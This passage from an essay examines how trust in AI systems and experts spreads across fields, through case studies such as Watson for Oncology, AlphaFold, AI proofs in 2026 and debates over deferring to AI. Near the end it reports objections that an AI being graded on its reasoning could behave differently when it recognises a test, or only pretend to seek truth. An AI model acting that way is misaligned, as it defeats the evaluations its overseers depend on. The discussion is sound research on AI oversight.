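By the time these results came in, the idea of the centaur had spread well beyond chess. Regan notes that the economist Tyler Cowen had seen rankings much like Regan's own while writing *Average Is Over*, a book about the future of work. Silberzahn (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the chess result "to the enterprise in general" and told businesses that their next competitor would be a human who worked better with a machine than they did. When he wrote this, the latest correspondence chess champion to finish ahead of the field with computer help had needed only a few wins.

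In this case, people carried over trust in a method of working rather than in a particular adviser. The method had an excellent record in chess, where the rules are fixed and every game has a result. Teams could practise, see what worked and change their process. A company deciding whether to enter a new market makes that decision once, and may never learn whether its managers improved on the AI's recommendation.

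The chess comparison can also be used to predict that human help will stop being useful. *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described software engineering as in a "centaur phase" that may be very brief. He is still arguing from one domain to another, but he at least takes into account that human help eventually stopped being useful in chess.

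Programming provides some direct evidence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding assistant from October 2025 to April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, while the assistant made most of those about how to do it. Sessions succeeded more often when the person knew more about the subject. However, experts may choose different tasks or describe them better, and without a comparison with the assistant working alone, it is unclear from these results how much the human partner added.

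### Combinations in controlled experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). At that difference, a random result from the combination would beat a random result from the better of the two alone about 44% of the time.

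Combinations of humans and AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. A company that compares its staff's performance before and after they receive an AI system could therefore see a large improvement and conclude that the combination works, even if the AI would have done better alone.

The averages combine two opposite effects. Adding the AI improved on both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with three tasks from one study, two of which show the contrast clearly.

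| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The human partner has to judge whose answer to use when only one of them is right, and a simple calculation estimates how often the teams chose correctly. It assumes that the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated, and that the team is right whenever both of them are. With hotel reviews, exactly one of them is right about 48% of the time, and in 69% of those cases it is the AI. To reach 69% accuracy overall, the team must have chosen the right answer in only about 60% of those cases, so it would have done better by always following the AI. With birds, the team must have chosen the right answer in about 86% of such cases, while always following the person would have given 61%.

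If the AI's accuracy on hotel reviews rose to 95% and the person's stayed at 55%, the AI would be right in 94% of the cases where exactly one of them was. The person would then improve the team only by choosing the right answer in those cases more than 94% of the time. This may help explain why human-computer teams can lose their advantage over computers alone as the computers improve. The computer's mistakes become rare, and people have to be extremely good at spotting them to be worth consulting.

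The type of task also made a difference. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on decisions between fixed options, but gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing text or making images. The gain rested on only 34 results and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative tasks let people supply an idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, by contrast, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned each partner separate parts of the task in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, which could also have been due to chance.

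Giving people the AI's explanations or confidence level made no significant difference. This matters when people cannot check the answers, because they may have little else to go on.

The experiments predate current AI systems, and their results varied greatly for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. Comparing a combination with the better partner is also a demanding standard. Chance helps determine which partner comes out ahead, so the winner's measured performance will be slightly too high on average, especially when the two are close. This bias cannot easily explain a loss as large as 0.54. The studies also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone.

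### Mixed groups of diagnosticians

In medical diagnosis, much depends on how people and AI combine their answers. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* lists diagnosis among the tasks on which AI alone has beaten both people and human–AI combinations. But the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which mixed groups did best. The researchers took more than 2,100 short case descriptions with known diagnoses and over 40,000 answers from medical professionals and five AI models, then simulated groups of people, AI models or both.

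Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians, but adding people still improved the results because people often knew the answer when the models were wrong. The most accurate groups contained several people and several models. The simulation combined answers that people and models had already given, so no doctor had to read an AI's advice and decide whether to defer to it, as participants did in most of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed. A weaker member could therefore help without making the final decision.

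The advantage was greatest for open-ended questions with many possible answers. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated errors. If there are only two possible diagnoses, then when they agree, they are right 84% of the time. If their wrong answers are instead spread evenly over 100 possibilities, they will almost never make the same mistake, so when they agree, they are right more than 99% of the time. Real mistakes cluster more than this, since some diseases look alike.

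The researchers stress that they used written cases, not patients, and studied diagnosis but not treatment. The models were from an earlier generation. As AI models improve, people may correct fewer of the models' mistakes, so researchers will need to measure the best mix of people and models again.

### What a person can add when no result shows who was right

In all these studies, researchers knew the answers and could see which partner was better. That isn't possible in a domain where answers can't be checked, so if a person overrules an AI's forecast for the next century, nobody can tell whether the change made the forecast more accurate.

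Combining the person and the AI offers some insurance against this uncertainty. Choosing between them by coin toss would give the right answer about the hotel reviews 64% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the two together. But that figure comes from an experiment in which some participants were also told how accurate the AI was on similar cases. A person without this information might choose less well, and no one could measure how much accuracy was lost.

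People can sometimes expose a mistake without knowing the right answer. Edwards did this by making his engines examine a move they had rejected, and Cramton and Stephen did it by comparing two programs. Someone using an AI to choose a long-term strategy can ask it to work through an option it has dismissed, or look for contradictions between two systems' answers. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, because both systems may have learned the same mistake. Chess analysis eventually reaches positions where the winner is obvious, whereas working through a political strategy may only produce more predictions that nobody can check.

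A person may also know things that the AI doesn't, as when a manager knows that two colleagues refuse to work together or that a supplier's promises are unreliable. Such facts can often be checked even when the final decision can't. In decisions such as the students' choice between internship offers, the person's preferences also partly determine which answer is best. A person can contribute in both ways without being better than the AI at predicting what will happen.

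An independent opinion can also help, for the same reason it helped the diagnostic groups. The person has to form it before seeing the AI's answer, because someone who reads the answer first and then agrees is close to Goldman's disciple, whose agreement adds little. Independence may be hard to preserve over time. Two people who learn a subject from the same AI system may share its mistakes even when they answer separately, and in a domain without outcomes to check against, they could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

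## Cases where success in one field was taken as a licence in another

Trust in centaurs spread from chess to business, and trust in a particular product, company or scientist can spread between fields in the same way. Some decisions based on such trust are now old enough to judge by their results.

### Watson, from a quiz show to cancer treatment

In February 2011, IBM's computer system Watson played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against the show's two most successful champions. Watson won $77,147 over two games, while its opponents won $24,000 and $21,600. IBM's researchers had found that about 95% of the show's answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, so the task suited a system that searched text. Watson also estimated how likely each answer was to be right. When it answered "Toronto" in the category of US cities, it added five question marks to mark its low confidence.

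The day after the last broadcast, IBM announced that it would apply the technology to medicine. A choice of cancer treatment is much harder to score than a quiz answer. The evidence includes doctors' abbreviated notes, the outcome may take years to become clear, and a patient who does badly on one treatment might have done worse on another.

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston signed a six-month, $2.4 million contract with IBM in 2012 to build a Watson system that would advise on leukaemia. Officials extended the contract twelve times, and IBM's fees reached $39.2 million. When auditors from the University of Texas System reviewed the project in 2016, it had cost about $62 million in total, and doctors were not using the system to treat patients. The auditors criticised how officials had awarded and paid for the contracts, but explicitly did not judge the science. Their report shows that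 the centre kept paying for an unfinished product, but it doesn't show whether Watson gave bad advice.

Evidence about the advice came from a second product, Watson for Oncology, which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped to train. In 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM presentations from the previous year described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The trainers had used small numbers of invented patients and treated the choices of a few specialists as the right answers, so the system had not learned from what happened to real patients. In one case, a man was bleeding severely and the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said this case was a test and involved no real patient.

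Hospitals that bought the product therefore relied on IBM's word and on the reputation of a famous cancer centre. Some may have bought it more for the name than for the advice. According to the presentations, a doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that the hospital had bought the product partly for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases.

Supporters could point to studies of how often Watson's recommendations matched doctors' choices. At a hospital group in India, they matched a specialist panel's choices in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases, after the panel had reconsidered the cases where the two first differed. At a South Korean hospital, they matched doctors' choices in only 49% of colon cancer cases. Nobody compared the recommendations with how patients fared, so neither figure is a track record like Watson's quiz score. Where the Korean doctors' choices differed from Watson's recommendations,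 either may have been right, or both may have been acceptable.

In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The press reported a price of just over $1 billion, although IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health data companies. Those companies made up most of the sale, so the loss is only indirect evidence about the cancer products.

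Watson for Oncology, IBM's treatment adviser, shared little with the quiz-show system except its name. As in umbrella branding, IBM risked the name's reputation if the new product proved faulty. That did little to protect the first customers, because hospitals had to buy the product before anyone could discover its faults.

### AlphaFold and the blind test

Watson had no test in medicine comparable to its test on television. The main task of AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is predicting the shapes of proteins, and a test for that task existed before AlphaFold did. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, which help determine what the proteins do. Since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have collected the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out,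 or soon will, but have not published. Every two years, teams predict the shapes from the sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results.

The main score runs from 0 to 100. An assessor lays the predicted structure over the real one, calculates what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions, and averages the four percentages. If the percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 85. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers regarded anything above about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

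AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how closely its distances to neighbouring parts of the protein would match those in an experimental structure. A score above 90 means very high confidence, while one below 50 often indicates a stretch with no fixed shape. When DeepMind predicted the structures of nearly all human proteins in 2021, 36% of the amino acids scored above 90 and 58% scored above 70. Two parts of a protein can each have a high score even when their relative position is uncertain, so AlphaFold provides a separate estimate of that uncertainty.

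Later comparisons with experiments mostly supported the predictions but found limits. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024), in *Nature Methods*, found a median difference of 1.0 ångström between predicted and experimental structures, compared with 0.6 between experimental structures of the same protein from different kinds of crystal. About a tenth of the most confident predictions contained substantial errors. Terwilliger and colleagues recommended treating predictions as valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but do not replace them.

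A drug molecule has to fit into a pocket on a protein, and a small error in the predicted shape of that pocket can matter more than a large one elsewhere. Karelina, Noh and Dror reported in 2023 that AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of these pockets much better than older methods did. The improvement did not carry over even to the next step, predicting how drugs would sit in the pockets. Those predictions were no better with AlphaFold 2's structures than with the older models, and much worse than with experimental structures.

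Lyu and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2024. They searched very large libraries for molecules that would bind to either of two proteins, then tested the candidates in the laboratory. Searches that used AlphaFold's structures found active molecules about as often as searches that used experimental structures. Two proteins are a small sample, but the researchers chose the molecules before knowing whether they would work, so this was a fairer test of usefulness than fitting drugs whose positions were already known.

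### From protein shapes to "all disease"

DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI. In *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI*, Nolan (2025) reported in July 2025 that the company, born from the AlphaFold breakthrough, was preparing for its first human trials. Quartz (2026) quotes the company on its "mission to solve all disease". AlphaFold's results at CASP, which tests protein structure prediction, don't support a claim that broad. Curing a disease also requires knowing which protein to target and finding a molecule that reaches it in a living patient without doing too much harm.

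Isomorphic Labs has worked on some of those further steps. In February 2026, it announced that its new drug design engine had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of predicting where molecules attach to proteins. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule correctly in about a quarter of the structures least like the training data, and the new engine did so in about half. The gap was smaller for structures more like the training data.

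Patients have not yet tried any of the resulting drugs. Hassabis had said the company would have drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025, but Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reports that in January he moved the date to the end of 2026. He later said he had misspoken and meant preclinical tests, according to Quartz. When the company announced $5 billion in new investment on 17 November 2026, bringing its total to more than $7.7 billion, it had still not begun a clinical trial, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). In its announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology. MoveTheNeedle.news notes that the company did not publish the data, name its first candidate or give a date for the first dose.

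Fortune (2026) quotes Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, calling real laboratory work "humbling". In the same article, Fiona Marshall of the drug company Novartis suggests that AI could eventually save five years of discovery time, but not the time needed for human safety trials.

The investment does not prove that investors were too credulous. Pharmaphorum puts Isomorphic's estimated value at $50 billion. An investor who sees a one-in-ten chance that the company will someday be worth $600 billion could sensibly buy at that price, even if they thought they would probably lose money. Investors also had Isomorphic's partnerships with large drug companies as evidence, and Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, notes that the money is meant to help the company move from AI models to medicines. A health ministry would need far stronger evidence to plan its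 budget around the end of disease.

Drugs from other companies are further along. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that as of October 2026, American regulators had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. It also reports that about 70% of drugs usually pass the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, 33% of those pass the second, and 25% to 30% of those pass the third. A drug entering trials therefore has about a 6% or 7% chance of passing all three. If 90% of drugs passed the first phase, that chance would rise only to between 7% and 9%.

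That calculation matters because the early record of AI drugs comes mostly from phase 1 trials. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the few AI drugs to reach trials have tended to do better in phase 1 than traditional drugs, an advantage that may not last in later testing. A candidate that Verge Genomics identified with AI for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, got no further than an early trial.

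The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In a phase 3 trial, it completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for an existing drug (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). American regulators are due to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). But its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and people dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Approval would show that computers can help design a successful medicine, but it would give little evidence about whether accuracy at predicting protein shapes leads to cures.

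### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hinton had an outstanding record in image recognition. In 2012, he and two students had won a photo-labelling contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

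Nine years after Hinton's forecast, demand for radiologists was higher than ever. Deena Mousa reported in the online magazine *Works in Progress* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and that radiologists' average income had risen by 48% since 2015, to $520,000. *The New York Times* reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

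He was partly right about what AI could do. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI had 44% fewer scans to read and found 29% more cancers. But making a task easier does not necessarily reduce the number of jobs. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, their total work would fall by 18%, and a 22% increase in patients would offset the reduction. Hospitals also had to consider regulation and legal liability, and most AI tools handled only a few of the conditions a radiologist looks for.

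Hinton's advice thus depended on medicine, law and economics as well as computer science, so it answered what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question. His record covered only the computer science. Even there, he had shown that he could build better systems, not that he could forecast when hospitals would adopt them. In the United States, a new doctor needs about five years to qualify as a radiologist, so if medical schools had followed his advice, hospitals would have begun to run short of new radiologists in the early 2020s and could not have fixed the shortage quickly.

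### The mathematics of 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that they had checked every step with several different programs, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In October, OpenAI had released 372 other results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, singles out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the problems that remain hard for a computer even when an approximate answer is enough.

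Some people quickly drew conclusions about other fields. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Alpöge's belief that his experience was "one dawn across science of something far greater". *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) extends the claim from mathematics to the wider world. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans at arguably the hardest kind of thinking. Even if that is right, concluding that AI must already be capable of the kinds of thinking people find easier would be projecting a human sense of difficulty onto it.

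The astrophysicist Adam Frank had already argued against such conclusions in October, in response to predictions that AI would soon "solve physics" and cure cancer. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, calls the results a real achievement but compares mathematics to chess. Formal rules govern both entirely, so both predictably suit machines that apply such rules step by step. The other sciences depend on experiments. AI can help design these, he argues, but cannot anticipate what a new and clever one will reveal. Scientists also study planets, living organisms and societies, which nobody can derive from axioms. A person has to live among them to know what they are and which questions are worth asking, and Frank thinks present AI is bad at this contextual understanding.

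The comparison with chess is better at explaining why a mathematical answer is easy to check than how AI found one. Computers have applied formal rules faster than people since the 1950s, but for most of that time they made no progress on the Riemann hypothesis.

AlphaFold is a counterexample to the strongest version of Frank's claim about experiments, because at CASP it predicted the results of experiments that nobody had published. But it was trained on well over 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades. Frank's argument is most convincing in fields that have no such collection of results, or where scientists don't yet know what to measure.

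Aaronson, a computer scientist, makes the best opposing case. He admits that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but argues that mathematical progress eventually advances the rest of science and technology. He has no doubt that once mathematicians understand the new ideas, they will find new uses for them, some practical. Accepting this argument doesn't require trusting an AI's opinions about physics, because physicists would use the theorems as tools and test the resulting theories with their own experiments.

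Someone could add that general ability probably contributed to the proofs and should help in other fields too. The correlation between benchmarks supports this, as does the progress of AI forecasters. This is a good reason to expect these systems to do better in physics than a chess engine would, but not to expect them to do as well there as in mathematics.

Part of the success in mathematics may come from checking. Suppose a system finds a correct proof on only 1% of its independent attempts. If it makes 500 attempts and a program such as Lean rejects all the bad ones, the chance of getting a correct proof is more than 99%. If the same system is given a question whose answer nobody can check, its user gets one answer with a 1% chance of being right. The real success rates are probably very different, but any system that can discard its failures will look more reliable than its individual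 answers are. Rejecting a wrong theory in physics requires an experiment, and some experiments take years.

Proving a theorem also does not show that a system can explain it. Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who trusts the computer's assessment of the Riemann proof but does not yet understand why the theorem is true. Romero reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages and which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture but found OpenAI's paper on it impossible to read without an AI's help.

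For many mathematicians, explanation is the main purpose of their subject. In Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because nobody could do it without new insights, which other mathematicians then learned. If an AI can solve one with a proof nobody can follow, its record of solved problems is weaker evidence of understanding, even within mathematics.

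### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Five days after the Riemann announcement, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. It also listed past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

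Leaders of rival companies objected, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he distinguishes between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he says is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. He adds that society may need to slow or stop some uses, for example to protect jobs. He also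 accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building different products, and *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

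People in favour of handing over decisions to AI argue from its track record. As Mills describes their reasoning, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They point to self-driving cars, arguing that if statistics show these cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less or not at all.

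The argument about cars is sound for driving, because it uses a record of driving to decide who should drive. Anyone can count crashes per mile, provided they compare similar roads and weather. The argument doesn't support letting an AI distribute a society's wealth, because people disagree about what a fair distribution would be, so there is no agreed measure of failure like a crash. The word "demonstrably" also limits the more general version of the argument to decisions whose results someone can measure.

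Mathematics indirectly influenced the discussion of whether AI should govern, but none of the people in these reports argued that AI's ability to prove theorems was a reason to let it govern. Mills writes that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced insiders that superintelligence was imminent, which made the question seem urgent, and Wang was responding to Anthropic's mathematical result when he wrote about a handover. Treating proofs as a sign that AI will soon be better at everything also carries success in one domain over to many others.

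Wang and Altman appealed to the value of human agency and did not claim that AI would decide badly. Amodei similarly replied that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. If that is right, an AI could have a perfect record and still have no right to govern. The two camps Axios described therefore agree in public about government, but they have said much less about decisions that fall between driving a car and running a country, such as who gets a loan or which patients a hospital treats first. All these companies sell AI systems and want the public's approval, so their leaders have commercial reasons to make their positions sound attractive.

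### When carrying over trust proved right

AlphaFold also shows that trust can carry over successfully. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. The company began working on protein structure the same year. AlphaGo could not predict protein structures, and it had learned partly by playing against itself many times, which has no counterpart in biology. Anyone who expected DeepMind to succeed was therefore trusting its team and general approach. By 2020, results from CASP, a blind test of protein structure prediction, had shown that they were right. DeepMind had first entered CASP within two years of starting, so people did not have to wait long for evidence.

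The physicist Luis Alvarez had already won a Nobel Prize for his work on subatomic particles when he, his son Walter and two chemists proposed in 1980 that an asteroid had caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. They had found that rock from that time contained unusual amounts of iridium, a metal rare on Earth's surface but common in asteroids. Many palaeontologists were sceptical. In 1991, geologists identified a crater of the right age in Mexico, and most specialists now accept that the impact was the main cause. Walter was a geologist, so his father had expert help in the field he was entering, which Linus Pauling lacked for much of his campaign for vitamin C. But both men had Nobel Prizes, so a listener in 1980 could not have told from the prizes alone which of them to believe.

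A few cases like these cannot show how often such trust is justified, because writers choose the memorable ones. Suppose companies and governments make 100 such decisions, of which 80 turn out well and 20 badly. If the public hears about half the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, it will know of ten failures and four successes. More than 70% of the famous cases will then be failures, although only 20% of the decisions were. Stories of brilliant outsiders create the opposite bias, because people remember Alvarez and forget the physicists whose theories about dinosaurs failed.

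The cases are also poor evidence of what caused each decision. MD Anderson might have hired IBM even if Watson had lost on television, and Isomorphic might have attracted investors with its later work alone. To find out how often trust carried from one field to another turns out to be justified, and how much an unrelated success contributes to that trust, a researcher would have to record decisions and the reasons for them as people make them, then follow every decision to its outcome. Hospitals now signing contracts for AI systems would be a good place to start.

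## How to limit deference to what has been shown

A hospital deciding on a contract this year can't wait for that research, but it can still choose which tasks to trust a system with, how much to risk on its advice, and what evidence would change those choices. This scoped deference covers only the tasks, conditions and stakes for which there is evidence.

### Splitting the question

In *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, the mathematician Wen Yang (2026) imagines an AI system that proposes a plan for sharing public services among several districts. Software has checked a formal proof that, under the model's assumptions, no other permitted plan costs less. But residents of some districts object that they would have to wait far too long.

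The residents may be right even though the proof is correct. The proof shows which plan is cheapest under a list of assumptions and requirements, and the council can defer to it on that point without knowing the system's track record. The council only needs someone to confirm that the formal statement describes the real service.

The model must include estimates of how many people in each district will use the service and how long each case will take. The proof doesn't show that these assumptions are accurate, so they need separate evidence. The council can compare them with past records and, a year later, with what happened. If the plan is only 2% cheaper than the next best one and estimates of demand are often wrong by 10%, the other plan could easily turn out cheaper. The council could use the system to find the cheapest plan under a range of estimates.

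No proof or record can show how long a wait is acceptable. The people affected have to argue about that with the institutions responsible for the service. Yang suggests that experts turn a complaint about waiting into a new requirement, such as a maximum wait, and ask whether any plan can meet it. Suppose the original plan costs 10 million a year and leaves one district waiting 40 days, while the cheapest plan with a 14-day limit costs 11.5 million. If the system proves both figures, everyone can see that the argument is over spending an extra 1.5 million a year to shorten that district's wait by 26 days.

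Yang uses the term "revisable epistemic control" for acting on present judgments while keeping practical ways to question and change them. Residents who object to a plan need a way to reach an institution that can change it, and officials need the time and understanding to respond. Yang also asks how people will learn enough mathematics to help rethink such plans if machines produce results faster than people can understand them.

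How well splitting a question works depends on who splits it. If the AI system also writes the list of requirements, it may leave out waiting times, and a proof about cost won't reveal the omission. Residents noticed it because they would have to wait, but people affected by a plan for 2100 may not have been born yet. Splitting also helps less when the checkable parts are minor. Experts can confirm the physics in a forecast for the next century, but the conclusion may depend mostly on guesses about politics.

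### Hidden answers and proxy questions

When people can't check an answer, they can test the adviser on proxy questions. These are similar questions whose answers people already know, chosen because success on them should predict success on the uncheckable one. The adviser must not have seen the answers, which is hard to ensure with AI systems trained on much of the internet.

In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own mathematical research while keeping the answers encrypted. Anyone could work on the questions for a week, with no rules about how to use AI, and the mathematicians did not grade the results. In a more formal test, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), they graded four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three built by university teams. Stricter rules make it easier to tell how much of a success is due to the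 system and how much to the people using it.

Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate. A system that can solve 80% of such problems will get fewer than seven right about one time in eight. Hidden answers can also help with open-ended work, as when Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers. But this takes a lot of experts' time, and each paper is useful only until its results become public.

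Choosing the proxy is harder than hiding the answer, because nobody can measure how well the proxy correlates with answers that don't exist. The short-run questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to believe, though they had seemed a reasonable proxy.

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong ...?*, its account of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute adds that individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Any test of an adviser should include a comparison with simple rules like these. If only one in 20 of the events on a list happens, someone who always says "no" will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about the subject.

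Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes when the institute scored them. More will resolve in 2030, and the institute can then check whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight. If accuracy over one year correlated at 0.6 with accuracy over three years but at only 0.2 with accuracy over eight, a one-year record would be almost no guide to 2100. If the correlation were still 0.6 over eight years, the case for trusting good forecasters further ahead would be stronger, though the pattern might not continue.

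### Grading the reasoning instead of the answer

Some AI researchers are considering how to defer to AI on work that is very hard to check, including AI safety research. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt treats deference as a matter of degree. Developers could defer fully on some tasks while people keep doing others. For example, people could keep making strategic choices until AI systems were good enough to take over. In his plan, people also keep long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern Earth.

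Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to make companies fix problems that customers notice quickly. He is more worried about judgment where feedback is poor. Testers therefore need evidence that an AI's good judgment extends to tasks they could not have checked, but he doubts that tests will provide high assurance.

He also suggests a test that would be difficult to carry out with people. Researchers could give an AI a particular way of weighing evidence, limit it to information available at some past date, and see what it would have predicted. They could use this test to compare several ways of reasoning, then combine them if it remained unclear which was best.

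In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Joshua Clymer proposes grading how AI agents reach their conclusions. Graders would look at how an agent responds to evidence and whether it identifies important uncertainties. They would choose topics they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid questions like whether guns should be legal. Several agents, each trained slightly differently, would then research and debate a hard question. Clymer thinks developers should defer to the result if the process reaches better conclusions than people otherwise would. To test this, he suggests training the agents without data from after 2020 and checking whether they can forecast events and discover important results from those years.

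Clymer was answering an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, made in the comments on an earlier proposal. Yudkowsky argued that if people can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones, training an AI to win their approval will teach it to produce whatever they find convincing. He imagined a foundation that wrongly believes advanced AI is decades away and holds an essay contest to find its own mistakes. Its judges keep giving the prize to people who say there is even less to worry about. He asked how an AI trained on those judges' decisions could tell the foundation it was wrong.

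Clymer replies that graders don't need to know the right conclusion if they can recognise good ways of improving beliefs. A teacher who hasn't worked out the answer can similarly see that a student has ignored half the data. Tetlock's finding that experts who changed their minds readily were more accurate is some evidence for this.

But one reader objected that the real danger is subtly flawed work that is hard to tell from good work. Another pointed out that an AI could behave differently on the test if it can tell original research from work that people already know how to judge. Withholding the knowledge it would need to tell them apart could make it useless for many kinds of research. Clymer accepts that his proposal fails if an AI only pretends to seek the truth.

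Graders' approval of an agent's reasoning is another proxy for whether the agent is right. It is a good reason to defer on subjects where researchers have found that such reasoning leads to right answers. How far this holds for other subjects is an open question.

### How much agreement is worth

Another approach is to ask several advisers and see whether they agree. As in Goldman's example of the disciple, agreement counts for much less if the advisers share their mistakes. Researchers can measure how often AI systems share mistakes by giving them questions with known answers.

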